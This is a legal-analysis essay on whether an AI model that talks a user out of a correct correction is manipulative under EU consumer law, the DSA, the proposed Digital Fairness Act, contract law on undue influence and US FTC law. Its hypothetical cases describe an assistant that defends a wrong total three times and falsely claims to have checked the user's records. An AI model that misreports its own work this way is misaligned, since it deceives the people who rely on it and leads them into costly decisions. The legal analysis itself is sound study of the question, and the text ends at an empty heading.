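An employer can supply a purpose that the provider lacked, for example by instructing the assistant to discourage staff from reopening finished work or not to admit errors. Akbulut and colleagues found that telling the model to use manipulative cues more than tripled the share of replies that contained them, which suggests that such instructions matter. The forecast case includes no such instruction.

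Some researchers look for intent in the system's own behaviour. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, cite a test under which a system has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. A record of a model planning to reassure the analyst instead of recounting the contracts might meet that test. But a court might not accept such a plan as a purpose, and the AI Act's ban uses the word "purposefully". *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) separates incentives from intent, so training could give a system an incentive to influence people without the system planning to do so.

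A test for manipulation could also ignore intention and consider only effects. One reason to do so is that the analyst loses the same opportunity to weigh the evidence whether or not anyone planned it. *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* starts from the affected person and argues that technology can manipulate people whether or not it has intentions. Human manipulators do not always have clear intentions either. The encyclopedia entry recounts the philosopher Kate Manne's example of Joan, who makes relatives who neglect her feel guilty by giving them extravagant gifts, without consciously intending to. A strict requirement of intent would also favour providers that avoid testing for manipulation. Automated training can select an effective tactic that nobody chose, and a provider that never tested for it could always say that it did not intend it.

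The case against defining manipulation by its effects alone begins with what people expect. Susser and colleagues point out that everyone knows unnoticed causes affect their decisions, but people do not expect someone to interfere deliberately. If effects were enough, a colleague who confidently misremembers a notice period and talks the office manager out of her correct reading would have manipulated her. Every persuasive mistake would be manipulation, and people who were only wrong would be accused of bad conduct. The law can treat carelessness as negligence without calling it manipulation.

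This is a convincing objection to judging by effects alone, but it does not defeat Klenk's view or the related position in the encyclopedia entry that an algorithm is manipulative if its designer took too little care to prevent manipulation. Under either view, much depends on what the provider knew or should have found out. The third reply looks like a serious product error if the provider had no reason to expect false reports of checks. But if customers had complained about such reports and the provider kept selling the assistant unchanged, it would be fair to call its conduct indifferent and the influence manipulative.

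## Testing for undue influence

Influence that a philosopher would call manipulative may still be lawful. Undue influence is a natural doctrine to try first because it concerns people who give way to someone else's persuasion, but consumer law and contract law test for it differently.

The consumer rule does not cover the forecast case because it protects only consumers, meaning natural persons acting outside their trade or profession. The subscriber is a firm, and the analyst was doing her job. The rule's other conditions still matter to people who pay for an assistant themselves. In the household case, a variant of the forecast case, the analyst has a private subscription to the same assistant and asks it how much she can spend on a holiday. It counts a €2,000 tax refund twice. When she points this out, it defends its figure with the same three replies, the last of which falsely reports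 a check against her bank statements. She withdraws the correction and pays a travel agency €2,000 that she does not have.

### The conditions of the consumer rule

Article 2(j) of the European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive defines undue influence as exploiting a position of power over a consumer to apply pressure, in a way that "significantly limits the consumer's ability to make an informed decision". The trader need not use or threaten force. Under Article 8, a practice is aggressive, and therefore unfair, if it meets all of these conditions:

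1. The trader uses harassment, coercion or undue influence. For undue influence, this means both a position of power and pressure.
2. The practice significantly impairs the average consumer's freedom of choice about the product, or is likely to.
3. It thereby causes the consumer to take a transactional decision that he or she would not otherwise have taken, or is likely to.

The conduct must also be a commercial practice, which means an act or statement by a trader directly connected with promoting, selling or supplying a product to consumers. The directive applies after a purchase as well as before it, so replies to an existing subscriber can qualify. A provider might object that the replies are the product itself, not a practice connected with supplying it. That objection is fair for a reply that only restates a total, but weaker when the assistant reports having run a check, because the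 reply is then a claim about the service's performance.

The directive helps the user in two ways. An authority can rely on the likely effect of a practice and does not have to prove that a particular person gave way. Under Article 11, courts or authorities can also order a trader to stop a practice without proof of loss, intention or negligence. The difficulty of finding an intention behind an assistant's replies therefore matters less under the directive than in most philosophical accounts of manipulation.

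### Whether an assistant's provider has a position of power

The Court of Justice decided its two most relevant cases, *Orange Polska* and *Compass Banca*, by looking for pressure, and did not define a position of power in either. Superior knowledge, fluency and the user's dependence on the tool might give the provider of an assistant such a position.

Superior knowledge is the most obvious candidate, because the provider knows how its assistant works and where it tends to fail, and the user generally does not. But every garage and pharmacy also knows more than its customers. That may not be a problem, because an expert who applies no pressure does not break the rule, and a garage owner who uses a customer's ignorance to frighten him into buying new brakes seems a proper target for it. *Opinion of Advocate General Emiliou delivered on 25 April 2024*, a non-binding opinion written to advise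 the Court in *Compass Banca*, offers some support. Emiliou observes that the parties to a consumer contract are usually unequal, particularly when one owes the other money.

The DSA Observatory (2026), a research project on EU platform regulation, proposes that the law state explicitly that exploiting "digital asymmetry" breaches a trader's duty of professional diligence. Although the proposal concerns the directive's general ban on unfair practices rather than the definition of undue influence, it suggests that superior knowledge is currently an uncertain basis for a claim.

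Fluency is a weaker basis for finding undue influence. A well-written reply may persuade the reader, as a well-written brochure may, but it gives the provider no power over the reader.

Dependence is a more promising basis for finding a position of power. Someone who has kept three years of household records in an assistant, and cannot easily export them, loses something by leaving. Article 9 of the directive lists disproportionate barriers to switching to another product or trader among the factors for identifying aggressive practices. But the trader must exploit the position to apply pressure, and in the household case none of the replies mentions the user's records or what she would lose by leaving. In the third reply, the assistant exploits a milder form of dependence, her reliance on it to read her bank statements. She could have opened the statements herself, so a court would probably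 not find a position of power on these facts.

### Pressure

*Orange Polska* (2019) concerned a Polish telecoms company whose courier brought customers their contracts and waited while they decided whether to sign. The ECJ described undue influence as influence that actively involves, through a degree of pressure, "the forced conditioning of the consumer's will". Such influence need not be unlawful in itself. The courier's presence alone was not undue influence, even though customers could not study the documents at their convenience.

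The Court required further conduct that would make consumers uncomfortable or confuse their thinking. Its examples included a warning that anyone who delayed signing would get worse terms or risk a contractual penalty or the suspension of the service. Another was a courier telling the customer that he would receive a poor assessment from his employer if the customer refused to sign.

In most of these examples, the customer has something to lose by refusing. After any of the assistant's three replies, the user can close the window and keep her own figure without consequence. The courier's poor assessment is different because it works on the customer's sympathy. An assistant would be doing nearly the same thing if it told a user that her complaint would get a support worker into trouble, but not if it praised her careful eye.

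The user's best argument is that the replies confused her thinking. The CJEU's *Affaire C-646/22 Compass Banca* (2024) repeats that language but limits its use. Compass Banca, an Italian lender, offered personal loans together with insurance against unrelated risks, and customers signed both contracts at the same time. Some may have believed they could not get the loan without the insurance. Italy's competition authority called the practice aggressive and fined the bank €4.7 million. The Court held that presenting the two offers together, without a pause between the signatures, did not in itself involve acts of pressure, even if it was likely to bias customers' choices.

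Emiliou argued that authorities must consider how a trader presents information, and that undue influence can work through presentation. The judgment does not exclude this, since it concerns only presentation on its own. But after *Compass Banca*, someone who complains of a misleading table or a flood of data needs to identify a separate act of pressure.

Article 9 also lists the timing, location, nature and persistence of the conduct. Persistence is the only factor that clearly supports a claim of undue influence in the household case, where the assistant defends the same figure three times. There is no threat or abusive language, no exploitation of a misfortune known to the trader and no barrier to leaving. Even the persistence is unusual, because each reply answers a message from the user. The assistant is more like a salesman who gives the same answer to three calls from a customer than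 one who telephones the customer three times. The claim would be stronger if the assistant reopened the subject after the user had moved on.

It is less clear whether the trader must know about the pressure. Agence Europe's *Court clarifies notion of unfair commercial practice in contracts* summarises *Orange Polska* as covering a trader or courier who "knowingly puts pressure" on the consumer. The CJEU's own restatement in *Compass Banca* refers to unfair conduct that has the effect of putting pressure on the consumer. That wording is the better guide, and it can apply to automated replies that nobody planned. A provider could still argue that it cannot "exploit" a position without some awareness of doing so.

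### The average consumer

A court would next consider how the replies would affect the average consumer, whom the directive describes as reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. The Court confirmed in *Compass Banca* that this standard is objective and does not depend on what the actual person knows. In the household case, the analyst's professional skill with forecasts would therefore not count against her. An unusually trusting person also could not ask the court to judge the replies by her own reaction.

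Compass Banca's customers had signed under a possible bias, and the Italian court asked whether the average consumer can have biases. The Court of Justice accepted that they can, but it must be duly established that the practice could, in the specific situation, affect a reasonably careful person enough to materially distort their behaviour. Hinrichs and De Hert (2025), in *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca*, consider this a rather high threshold and expect national courts to apply it differently. *Who is the average consumer?* (2024) also describes the bar as high, but notes that the Court mentioned circumstances beyond psychology, including the borrower's need for money, the complexity of the contracts and the short time available.

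Emiliou took a more generous view. He wrote that the average consumer may be unable to process information rationally in some situations, such as in a complex field or under emotional stress. On his reading, the standard excludes only people so careless that it would be disproportionate to protect them.

Persuasion experiments such as those by Jones and colleagues could help show a typical reaction. But the directive's preamble states that the average consumer test is not a statistical one, so no percentage is decisive.

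The third reply is the user's strongest evidence on this condition. A reasonably careful person might well ignore compliments and a quarterly table, but when the assistant specifically reports that it has compared the entries with her bank statements, she has what looks like a good reason to stop checking. If the other conditions were met, a court could find a significant effect on that basis.

The directive also protects groups who are particularly vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity, if the trader could reasonably foresee the effect on them. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, Article 5(3) of the proposed Digital Fairness Act would add to this list any specific misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair the consumer's judgment. A recently bereaved person using an assistant to sort out a pension might qualify, but someone who is merely in a hurry probably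 would not.

### Which decisions are transactional

Most disputes over a correction will fail on the last condition, even if the user can prove pressure. Article 2(k) defines a transactional decision as a consumer's decision whether, how and on what terms to buy a product, pay for it, keep it, dispose of it or exercise a contractual right in relation to it. A decision not to act can also count.

The CJEU reads the definition of "transactional decision" broadly. In *Trento Sviluppo v AGCM* (2013), a supermarket had advertised a laptop at a special price, but a customer who went to the shop could not get one. The Court held that the definition covers decisions directly related to a purchase, in particular the decision to enter the shop. A consumer can therefore take a transactional decision without buying anything.

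Even so, the decision must be connected with a purchase or one of the other matters on the list. A user who withdraws a correction decides what should go in a budget or forecast, but she does not normally decide anything about the assistant as a product. The table applies the definition to decisions that might follow the exchange in the household case.

| Decision | Is it transactional? | Reason |
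|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing the correction | Seldom | It concerns the content of an answer |
| Not claiming a refund that the provider's terms promise for wrong results | Yes | She refrains from exercising a contractual right |
| Renewing or upgrading the subscription | Yes | She decides to keep or buy the product |
| Continuing to use the assistant | Arguably | She keeps the service, though she may take no separate decision to do so |
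| Booking the holiday | Yes, but with a different trader | The provider did not promote, sell or supply the holiday |

Refunds are the main exception to the rule that withdrawing a correction does not count. If the terms offer a credit for each failed task, saying "this total is wrong" may be the first step in claiming it, and an assistant that talks the user out of the complaint also leads her to give up the credit. The terms are therefore worth checking for such a promise when an episode involves a private subscriber.

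Her actual loss comes from the holiday, but that does not help her case. Although she booked it as a consumer, Article 8 requires an effect on her freedom of choice "with regard to the product", and the provider's product is the assistant. The result might change if the provider earned a commission from the travel agency and the assistant recommended the agency's holidays, because the replies could then be part of promoting them.

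Subscription renewal is the clearest case. Suppose a user writes, shortly before her subscription renews, that she will cancel because the assistant cannot add up her income. The assistant replies that it has checked her statements and that its total is right. She believes it and lets the subscription renew. Renewing is a transactional decision, and the reply plausibly caused it. If she would have renewed anyway, because she uses the assistant mainly for recipes, the condition is not met.

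The European Commission's proposed Digital Fairness Act would make it easier to argue that continuing to use a service is a transactional decision. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, report that Article 3(3) clarifies that it is one. They describe this as codifying an interpretation that has already emerged under the current directive, so a claimant can make the argument now, though with less certainty. The proposed rules would apply 12 months after the regulation enters into force.

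How much this would change depends on what counts as continuing to use a service. On a broad reading, a user who accepts a wrong answer and asks the assistant to finish the budget has continued to use it, so almost any successful defence of a wrong answer would qualify. On a narrower reading, she must decide to stay with a service she would otherwise have left. This reading fits the rest of the test better, because the practice must still cause a decision she would not have taken otherwise. A user who meant to keep using the assistant whatever it said about the refund has not changed her mind about the service. Sibony and colleagues themselves say that whether the proposal protects consumers well in relation to AI agents needs further thought.

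### Misleading statements as an easier route

A user whose transcript contains a false statement should usually start with Article 6, on misleading actions, which requires neither a position of power nor pressure. A practice is misleading if it contains false information, or if its overall presentation is likely to deceive the average consumer even when each fact is correct. In either case, it must also be likely to lead the consumer to a transactional decision they would not otherwise have taken. In *Compass Banca*, the Court expressly left this route open for a practice that involves no undue influence.

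The false or deceptive information must concern a subject on a list. The list includes the product's main characteristics, such as its benefits, its fitness for purpose and the results to be expected from its use. It also includes the results of "tests or checks carried out on the product". That phrase does not quite fit the assistant's third reply, because the assistant claimed to have checked the user's bank statements, not to have been checked itself. The results to be expected from its use are a better basis, because the reply assures her that the total has been verified.

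The Court has applied these rules to a single mistaken answer. In *UPC Magyarország* (C-388/13, 2015), a Hungarian cable company gave a customer the wrong end date for a billing period, and he relied on it when he cancelled his contract. The Court held that wrong information given to one consumer could be a misleading practice, whether or not the company acted deliberately. A provider therefore could not defend itself by saying the false report was a rare error in one conversation. However, the customer's question concerned his own contract, so the link to a transactional decision was much closer than in the household case.

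Article 12 also makes it easier to prove that a statement is misleading. A court or authority can require the trader to produce evidence for a factual claim, and can treat the claim as inaccurate if the evidence is missing or insufficient. If the assistant claimed to have checked the bank statements, the obvious evidence would be a record showing that it opened them.

Article 7 covers misleading omissions, where a trader leaves out or obscures material information that the average consumer needs for an informed decision. A user can rely on it to challenge how the assistant was sold, as well as what it said in conversation. Suppose a provider knows that its assistant often claims to have run checks that it hasn't, and sells it to consumers as a tool that verifies their figures. Subscribing is clearly a transactional decision, so the user does not have to connect her withdrawn correction to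 a purchase. For a private subscriber, the sales page may therefore be better evidence than the transcript.

The fallback is the general ban in Article 5, which covers conduct that falls short of professional diligence and materially distorts the average consumer's economic behaviour. It requires neither pressure nor a false statement, so it might cover giving someone large amounts of accurate but irrelevant data. But the directive defines material distortion, too, by reference to a transactional decision. Only practices on the Annex I blacklist are banned without a case-by-case assessment, and the Court treats that list as exhaustive. Its closest entry forbids traders from demanding irrelevant documents, or persistently ignoring letters, to discourage people from claiming on an insurance policy. Nothing on the list covers arguing against a correction.

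### Undue influence in contract law

Max-EuP's *Commercial Practices, Aggressive*, an encyclopedia entry on European private law, describes the consumer rules as closely related to contract rules on threats and undue influence. The contract rules have one clear advantage for the firm in the forecast case because they don't require a consumer, though there must be a contract or gift that somebody wants to undo.

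Section 177 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, the American Law Institute's influential 1981 summary of American contract law, defines undue influence as unfair persuasion of someone who is under the persuader's domination, or whose relationship with the persuader justifies assuming that the persuader will not act against their welfare. If the other party to a contract used undue influence to get the victim's agreement, the victim can cancel the contract. The section's commentary treats an unfair bargain, a lack of independent advice and the victim's susceptibility as signs that the persuasion was unfair.

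An assistant does not dominate an analyst who is free to ignore it. A relationship of trust is easier to argue. Courts readily find one between a lawyer and a client, and a provider that markets its product as a trusted adviser makes its own position look similar. But a company that supplies software on standard business terms is ordinarily an arm's-length seller, and if those terms include a warning to check the output, it is harder to argue that the user was entitled to trust it. The user could reply that the warning means little if the assistant then tells her it has already checked.

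*Odorizzi v. Bloomfield School District*, which a California appeal court decided in 1966, is an example of excessive persuasion by an employer. Police had arrested Donald Odorizzi, a schoolteacher, on charges of homosexual activity, which was then a crime. After police had questioned and released him, and he had gone about 40 hours without sleep, the district superintendent and his school's principal came to his apartment. By his account, they said they had his best interests at heart, that there was no time to consult a lawyer, and that the district would fire him and publicise the case unless he resigned at once. He resigned. The charges were later dismissed, and he asked for his job back.

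The lower court had dismissed his claim. The appeal court revived it, holding that the facts he alleged could amount to undue influence, though not to duress or fraud. It did not decide whether his account was true. It described over-persuasion as pressure that "overcomes the will without convincing the judgment", and listed seven of its common features. Persuasion may be excessive when a number of these features are present together.

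| Feature of over-persuasion | In *Odorizzi*, as alleged | In the forecast case |
|---|---|---|
| An unusual or inappropriate time | Just after his arrest, when he had not slept | Ordinary working hours |
| An unusual place | His apartment | Her workplace |
| A demand to finish at once | He had to resign immediately | None |
| Extreme emphasis on the consequences of delay | Dismissal and publicity | None |
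| Several persuaders against one person | The superintendent and the principal | One assistant, though it replied three times |
| No independent adviser for the weaker party | He was alone | She could ask a colleague or the bookkeeper |
| A statement that there is no time for advice | Yes | None |

The forecast case has none of the seven. It would have some if the analyst had been working alone at midnight before a filing deadline and the assistant had warned her not to waste time asking the bookkeeper.

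A user who gives way only because she is worn down fits the court's description of over-persuasion. The analyst wrote that she must have misread the renewals line. If she meant it, the assistant had convinced her judgment with a false statement, and a lawyer would look first at misrepresentation. If she wrote it only to end the argument, undue influence describes her experience better. The transcript looks the same in both cases.

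### The English presumption and innocent third parties

English law makes undue influence easier for some claimants to prove. In *Royal Bank of Scotland v Etridge (No 2)* (2001), the House of Lords decided eight appeals, most involving wives who had offered the family home as security for their husbands' business debts. A claimant can raise a presumption of undue influence by proving that she placed trust and confidence in the other person, and that the transaction calls for an explanation because their relationship does not readily account for it. The other side must then produce evidence that she acted freely, for example that she had taken independent advice.

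The law presumes trust in some relationships, including those between solicitor and client or doctor and patient, but not between a software provider and its customer. The firm would therefore have to prove that it placed that kind of trust in the provider. The transaction would be a harder problem, because it is quite normal for a growing company to fit out a second office at a market price. The price may be more than the firm can afford, but nothing about the contract suggests that someone abused its trust.

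The main obstacle is that the builder and the landlord persuaded nobody. In *Etridge*, the husbands were the alleged wrongdoers, but the wives wanted to escape from contracts with the banks. The House of Lords held that a bank is on notice of a possible problem whenever a wife guarantees her husband's debts, or whenever another guarantor's relationship with the debtor is not commercial. The bank must then take reasonable steps to ensure the guarantor understands the risk, usually by having a solicitor confirm that the guarantor does. A builder who receives an order from a managing director has no comparable warning that an assistant misled one of the firm's analysts.

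Section 177 of the Restatement leads to the same result. If someone outside the contract exerted the influence, the victim can cancel unless the other party acted in good faith, had no reason to know of the influence, and gave value or materially relied on the deal. The builder did the work and knew nothing about the forecast. The result would be different if the builder had supplied the assistant to win the order, because the persuasion would then come from the builder's side of the contract.

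The assistant's influence is also not directly connected to the contracts, because it argued with the analyst and the managing director made the contracts. Its influence reached him only as a wrong number in a finished document, so he was misinformed, which is different from having his will overcome.

The forecast case takes place in an EU country, where the English doctrine will often not apply unless English or Irish law governs the contract. Several civil-law systems have rules with a similar purpose. Article 1143 of the French Civil Code covers a party who abuses the other party's dependence on it to obtain a commitment and a manifestly excessive advantage. But the firm did not depend on the builder, and the builder gained only its normal price. Article 3:44 of the Dutch Civil Code lets a person annul a transaction obtained by abusing circumstances such as dependence or inexperience,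 but it protects a contracting party who had no reason to suspect abuse by a third person.

### What cancelling a contract would recover

Even a successful claim would give the firm little. The usual remedy for undue influence is rescission, which undoes the contract and returns what each side handed over, but does not compensate for losses elsewhere. The firm's only contract with the provider is the subscription, which it signed before the argument about the forecast began, so the three replies cannot have induced the firm to sign.

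A later renewal could be different if the assistant had used the same methods to secure it. The firm would still need to prove unfair persuasion and either domination or trust. If the renewal had cost €6,000, the firm could recover at most that amount by cancelling it, possibly minus an allowance for the months of use. It would not recover the €150,000 spent on the second office.

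## Testing against dark-pattern rules

Unlike undue influence, dark-pattern rules do not require a regulator to find a position of power or pressure. However, legislators wrote these rules mainly for screen features such as hidden buttons, countdown timers and pre-ticked boxes, so applying them to a conversation takes some argument.

### Whether a conversation can be a dark pattern

An ordinary app's interface consists of buttons and menus. An assistant has few of these, so the user does nearly everything by writing messages and reading replies. She may only be able to change a forecast or cancel a subscription through the conversation. A reply that steers her away from either can have the same effect as a hidden button.

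The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) could be read to treat an assistant's arguments against correction as a dark pattern. It defines an online interface as any software, including websites and apps, and an assistant is software. Recital 67 in the preamble describes dark patterns as practices that distort or impair people's choices "either on purpose or in effect", so a regulator would not have to show that anyone intended the replies to have that effect.

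The main counterargument is that a reply is content rather than design. If a shop's employee emails a customer something false, a lawyer would call the email a misleading statement, not call the email program a dark pattern. Also, a designer decides where a button goes, but nobody at the provider chose the words of a particular reply. If every bad answer counted as interface design, the term would cover almost anything a company tells a customer.

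A reasonable way to distinguish a designed conversation from a misleading statement is to look at whether the tactic recurs. A provider that instructs its assistant to discourage complaints, or trains it to produce replies after which users stop objecting, has designed the conversation. Finding the same tactic in hundreds of transcripts would be good evidence of such design. If an assistant falsely says once that it checked something, that is easier to treat as a misleading statement.

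### Article 25 of the Digital Services Act

Article 25 forbids providers of online platforms from designing, organising or operating their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. These decisions do not have to concern purchases. Protected users include companies as well as individuals, so the firm in the forecast case would qualify if its provider were an online platform.

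A workplace assistant is almost certainly not an online platform. An online platform stores information at a user's request and disseminates it to the public, as a social network or marketplace does, whereas a workplace assistant shows its replies to the analyst and perhaps her colleagues. Some assistants also let users publish conversations or offer customised bots in a public store. Those features might count as a platform, but the analyst's private exchange would not be part of them. Searching the web does not bring an assistant under Article 25 either, because the DSA treats search engines as a separate category.

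Article 25 also excludes practices already covered by the UCPD or the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. A marketplace that hides the button for cancelling a paid membership falls under consumer law, and a misleading request for consent to tracking falls under the GDPR. Lawyers can disagree about how much Article 25 still covers. One example of what remains is a design that discourages people from reporting illegal content. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram had used dark patterns in their reporting tools.

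The most relevant decision so far is the Commission's December 2025 decision to fine the social network X €120 million under the DSA, partly for the blue checkmark on "verified" accounts. Anyone could buy the checkmark, and X did not meaningfully verify who was behind the account. The assistant's third reply in the forecast case similarly gives assurance of a check that never took place. But the checkmark was a fixed feature on every paying account, while the false report about the ledger appeared in one conversation.

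### The proposed ban on manipulative interfaces

The Digital Fairness Act is still a proposal, and its text may well change. According to the European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*, Apple, Google, TikTok and other companies told the Commission during its public consultation that existing EU law already deals with these harms. Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Digitalregeln*, cite a timetable under which the act would be fully binding by 2030 at the latest.

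Article 10(1) would ban interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or "likely to otherwise materially distort the economic behaviour of consumers", as the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog quotes it. Its wording resembles Article 25 of the DSA, but the ban is not limited to platforms, so it would cover an assistant's provider when the provider deals with consumers.

It is less clear whether manipulation about something other than a purchase would be enough. In the household case, the assistant persuades a private subscriber to accept a wrong holiday budget. She could argue that "deceive or manipulate" stands on its own, so she need not show any effect on her economic behaviour. The provider could reply that the word "otherwise" makes deception and manipulation two ways of distorting economic behaviour, and that the whole act concerns commercial practices. The provider's reading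 fits the text better. If it is right, users still face much the same obstacle as under the UCPD, where withdrawing a correction is usually not a transactional decision.

The relationship between the Digital Fairness Act and the DSA also needs clarifying. Busch and colleagues report that the new act would give way to the DSA where the two overlap. But Article 25 of the DSA gives way to the UCPD, and the European Commission proposes that references to the UCPD in other laws should in future mean the Digital Fairness Act. Read literally, each law would give way to the other for dark patterns on platforms. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), an adviser at the campaign network European Digital Rights, also asks for clarification.

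### The blacklist

The proposal adds a list of dark patterns that would always be unlawful. According to Dolejš in the Czech trade-press article *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, the full blacklist of unfair practices has 62 entries, ten of them dark patterns. Examples include falsely suggesting scarcity, presenting a refusal as the wrong choice, and making the highlighted option seem like the only one. Domínguez de Olazábal also mentions fake notifications, deliberately complicated ways of refusing, and repeated attempts to make people reverse their decisions.

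The entry on repeated attempts to reverse a decision comes closest to describing an assistant that argues against correction. In the ordinary sense of the words, the analyst decided that the total was wrong, and the assistant tried three times to change her mind. But the entry is probably meant for commercial choices, such as refusing an offer or leaving a service. As under the UCPD, the claim is also weaker because the assistant was only answering her messages.

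Under Article 10(3), the Commission could add to the digital part of the blacklist without a new law. In principle, it could add an entry on automated systems that falsely claim to have carried out a check. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog expects a dispute over the limits of this power, because the EU treaties reserve the essential elements of a law for the legislature. Sibony and colleagues would prefer a power that covered the whole blacklist, including offline practices.

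Domínguez de Olazábal welcomes the blacklist because deceptive design, though often already prohibited, has spread while regulators had to make a complex assessment in each case. This reasoning is strong for a pre-ticked box, which looks the same to everyone. It is weaker for an assistant's arguments, because a regulator would have to know whether the user was right before deciding whether the assistant should have given way.

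### What the proposal does about chatbots and AI agents

Articles 26 and 27 concern software that can conclude contracts for a consumer. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), by lawyers at the Irish firm William Fry, explains that consumers would choose on first use whether to confirm every contract, only some, or none. If the agent's provider is paid for proposing a contract, or has another conflict of interest, the agent would have to disclose this and get the consumer's confirmation, even if she had chosen to let it act alone.

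These rules would do little about a wrong budget. If the assistant in the household case booked the holiday itself, and the user had asked to confirm each contract, it would have to show her key information such as the price before she agreed. She would learn that the holiday costs €2,000, but not that she cannot afford it. The rules would do more if the travel agency paid a commission, because the assistant would have to disclose it. The forecasting assistant in the original case does not conclude contracts.

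Article 17 deals with addictive design. According to Fernandes and Palumbo's *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (2026), the term first appears in the operative part of EU legislation in this proposal and the proposed KIDS Act. The article recognises that certain interactions with AI can encourage compulsive use. A leaked draft covered AI systems that simulate personal relationships to prolong a conversation, according to Eastmoney's *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (2026). An assistant that calls itself the user's partner might resemble these systems, but one that prolongs an argument about a spreadsheet hardly encourages compulsive use.

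The main remedy in Article 17 is a setting that lets users turn such features off. Domínguez de Olazábal compares this to cookie banners and objects that it leaves people to protect themselves. She also asks whether a feature with an off switch could still violate the general ban on manipulation. A "do not argue with me" setting would raise the same question. Offering that setting should not excuse an assistant's false statement to a user who had not turned it on.

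According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025), the Commission's consultation listed customer service chatbots among the problems with digital contracts, alongside difficult cancellations. The proposal would address this with a right to reach a human. That could help a subscriber when the assistant fails to resolve a complaint about a wrong answer, if the right covers such complaints and not only questions about the contract.

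### Fines under the proposal

The 6% figure in news reports is the maximum fine the Commission itself could impose, as a share of a company's worldwide annual turnover. Xinhua's *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers* (2026) notes that the Commission can currently coordinate consumer enforcement but cannot take direct action. The proposed powers would cover large-scale infringements with an EU-wide dimension.

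For other cross-border cases that national authorities handle together, the maximum fine must be at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned, or at least €2 million if those figures are unavailable. A provider with €500 million in worldwide turnover, including €50 million in the countries concerned, could face a fine of up to €30 million from the Commission. Under the 4% rule, the national maximum would have to be at least €2 million. A false report in a single conversation would be unlikely to lead to either fine.

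### Section 5 in the United States

The United States has no general federal ban on dark patterns, so the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acts against them under Section 5 of the FTC Act and narrower laws on subscriptions and children's privacy. Only the FTC can enforce Section 5, so an injured user cannot sue under it.

The FTC set out its test for deception in a policy statement of 1983. A practice is deceptive if it meets three conditions:

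1. There is a statement, omission or practice that is likely to mislead.
2. It is likely to mislead a consumer who acts reasonably in the circumstances.
3. It is material, meaning likely to affect the consumer's "choice of or conduct regarding a product".

The FTC does not have to prove intent. The third condition may be easier to meet than the UCPD's requirement of a transactional decision, because "conduct regarding a product" could include relying on its output. A user who stops checking a total because the assistant says it has already checked it has arguably changed how she uses the product. The FTC has mostly applied the test to how companies sell things, so this reading is plausible but not settled law.

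Congress wrote the test for unfairness into the FTC Act in 1994. A practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, consumers cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. Small losses to many people can add up to a substantial injury. If 50,000 subscribers each paid $100 for a service they had tried to leave, the total injury would be $5 million.

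The FTC has a harder time getting money under Section 5 than the large settlements suggest. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the FTC could not use its main route to the federal courts to get refunds for consumers. The FTC still has slower routes to refunds, and it can get civil penalties when a company violates certain other laws, such as the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010 (ROSCA), which requires online subscriptions to have clear terms, informed consent and a simple way to stop the charges.

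### What American enforcers have punished

Amazon and Epic Games, the maker of the video game *Fortnite*, reached the two best-known dark-pattern settlements with the FTC.

| Case | Conduct, according to the FTC | Legal basis | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Prime (September 2025) | Signed people up for Prime without proper consent; made them go through four pages and six clicks to cancel | Section 5 and ROSCA | $2.5 billion: a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds. Amazon must offer a clear button to decline Prime and an easy way to cancel |
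| Epic Games (December 2022) | Used confusing buttons that let players buy items by accident; locked the accounts of people who disputed charges | Section 5, unfairness | $245 million for refunds. Epic must get clear consent to charges and may not lock accounts over disputes |

Epic also agreed to pay a $275 million penalty for violating children's privacy law. Neither settlement sets a binding precedent, but the judge in the Amazon case ruled shortly before trial that Amazon broke ROSCA by taking customers' billing details before disclosing Prime's terms.

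Both cases concern buying, cancelling or paying. The FTC could identify a charge, the screen that led to it and the people who paid. It did not have to decide whether an argument was fair, or what customers would have believed if they had heard a better argument. When an assistant talks an analyst out of a correct total, there is no such charge to identify.

### Official action on chatbot output

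The FTC has mostly pursued companies for what they claim about their AI products. In early 2025 it finalised an order against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human one. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000. A provider that sells its assistant as a reliable checker of figures, while knowing that it reports checks it never ran, could face a similar complaint.

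The FTC has shown more interest in chatbot output when children are at risk. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots. It issued the orders under its power to conduct studies, so it was not accusing any company of breaking the law.

State attorneys general went further in December 2025, when 42 of them wrote to 13 AI companies about "sycophantic and delusional outputs", asked for stronger safeguards and warned that such outputs might violate state law. The letter described serious harm, including deaths, and was mostly about chatbots that agree with users too readily. It shows that these officials consider the way a model converses a matter for consumer protection, which would help someone complaining about an assistant that argues against correction. But the letter is not a ruling,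 and the officials are unlikely to make an early priority of an assistant that defends a wrong revenue figure.

Federal policy has moved in the other direction. In December 2025 the FTC set aside its earlier order against Rytr, whose writing tool could generate fake customer reviews, partly because it believed the order unduly burdened AI innovation. The case would not rule out a complaint like the analyst's, because she was misled, whereas Rytr's users had asked for the text.

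The same month, President Trump ordered the FTC to issue a policy statement within 90 days on how Section 5 applies to AI models. The statement was to explain when federal law overrides state laws that require changes to "truthful outputs". That wording might make a state rule vulnerable if it bars an assistant from arguing by burying its user in accurate but irrelevant tables, but it should not threaten a rule against false reports of checks. Such a statement is only guidance, but anyone considering a complaint in the United States should check what is in force.

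### The free-speech objection

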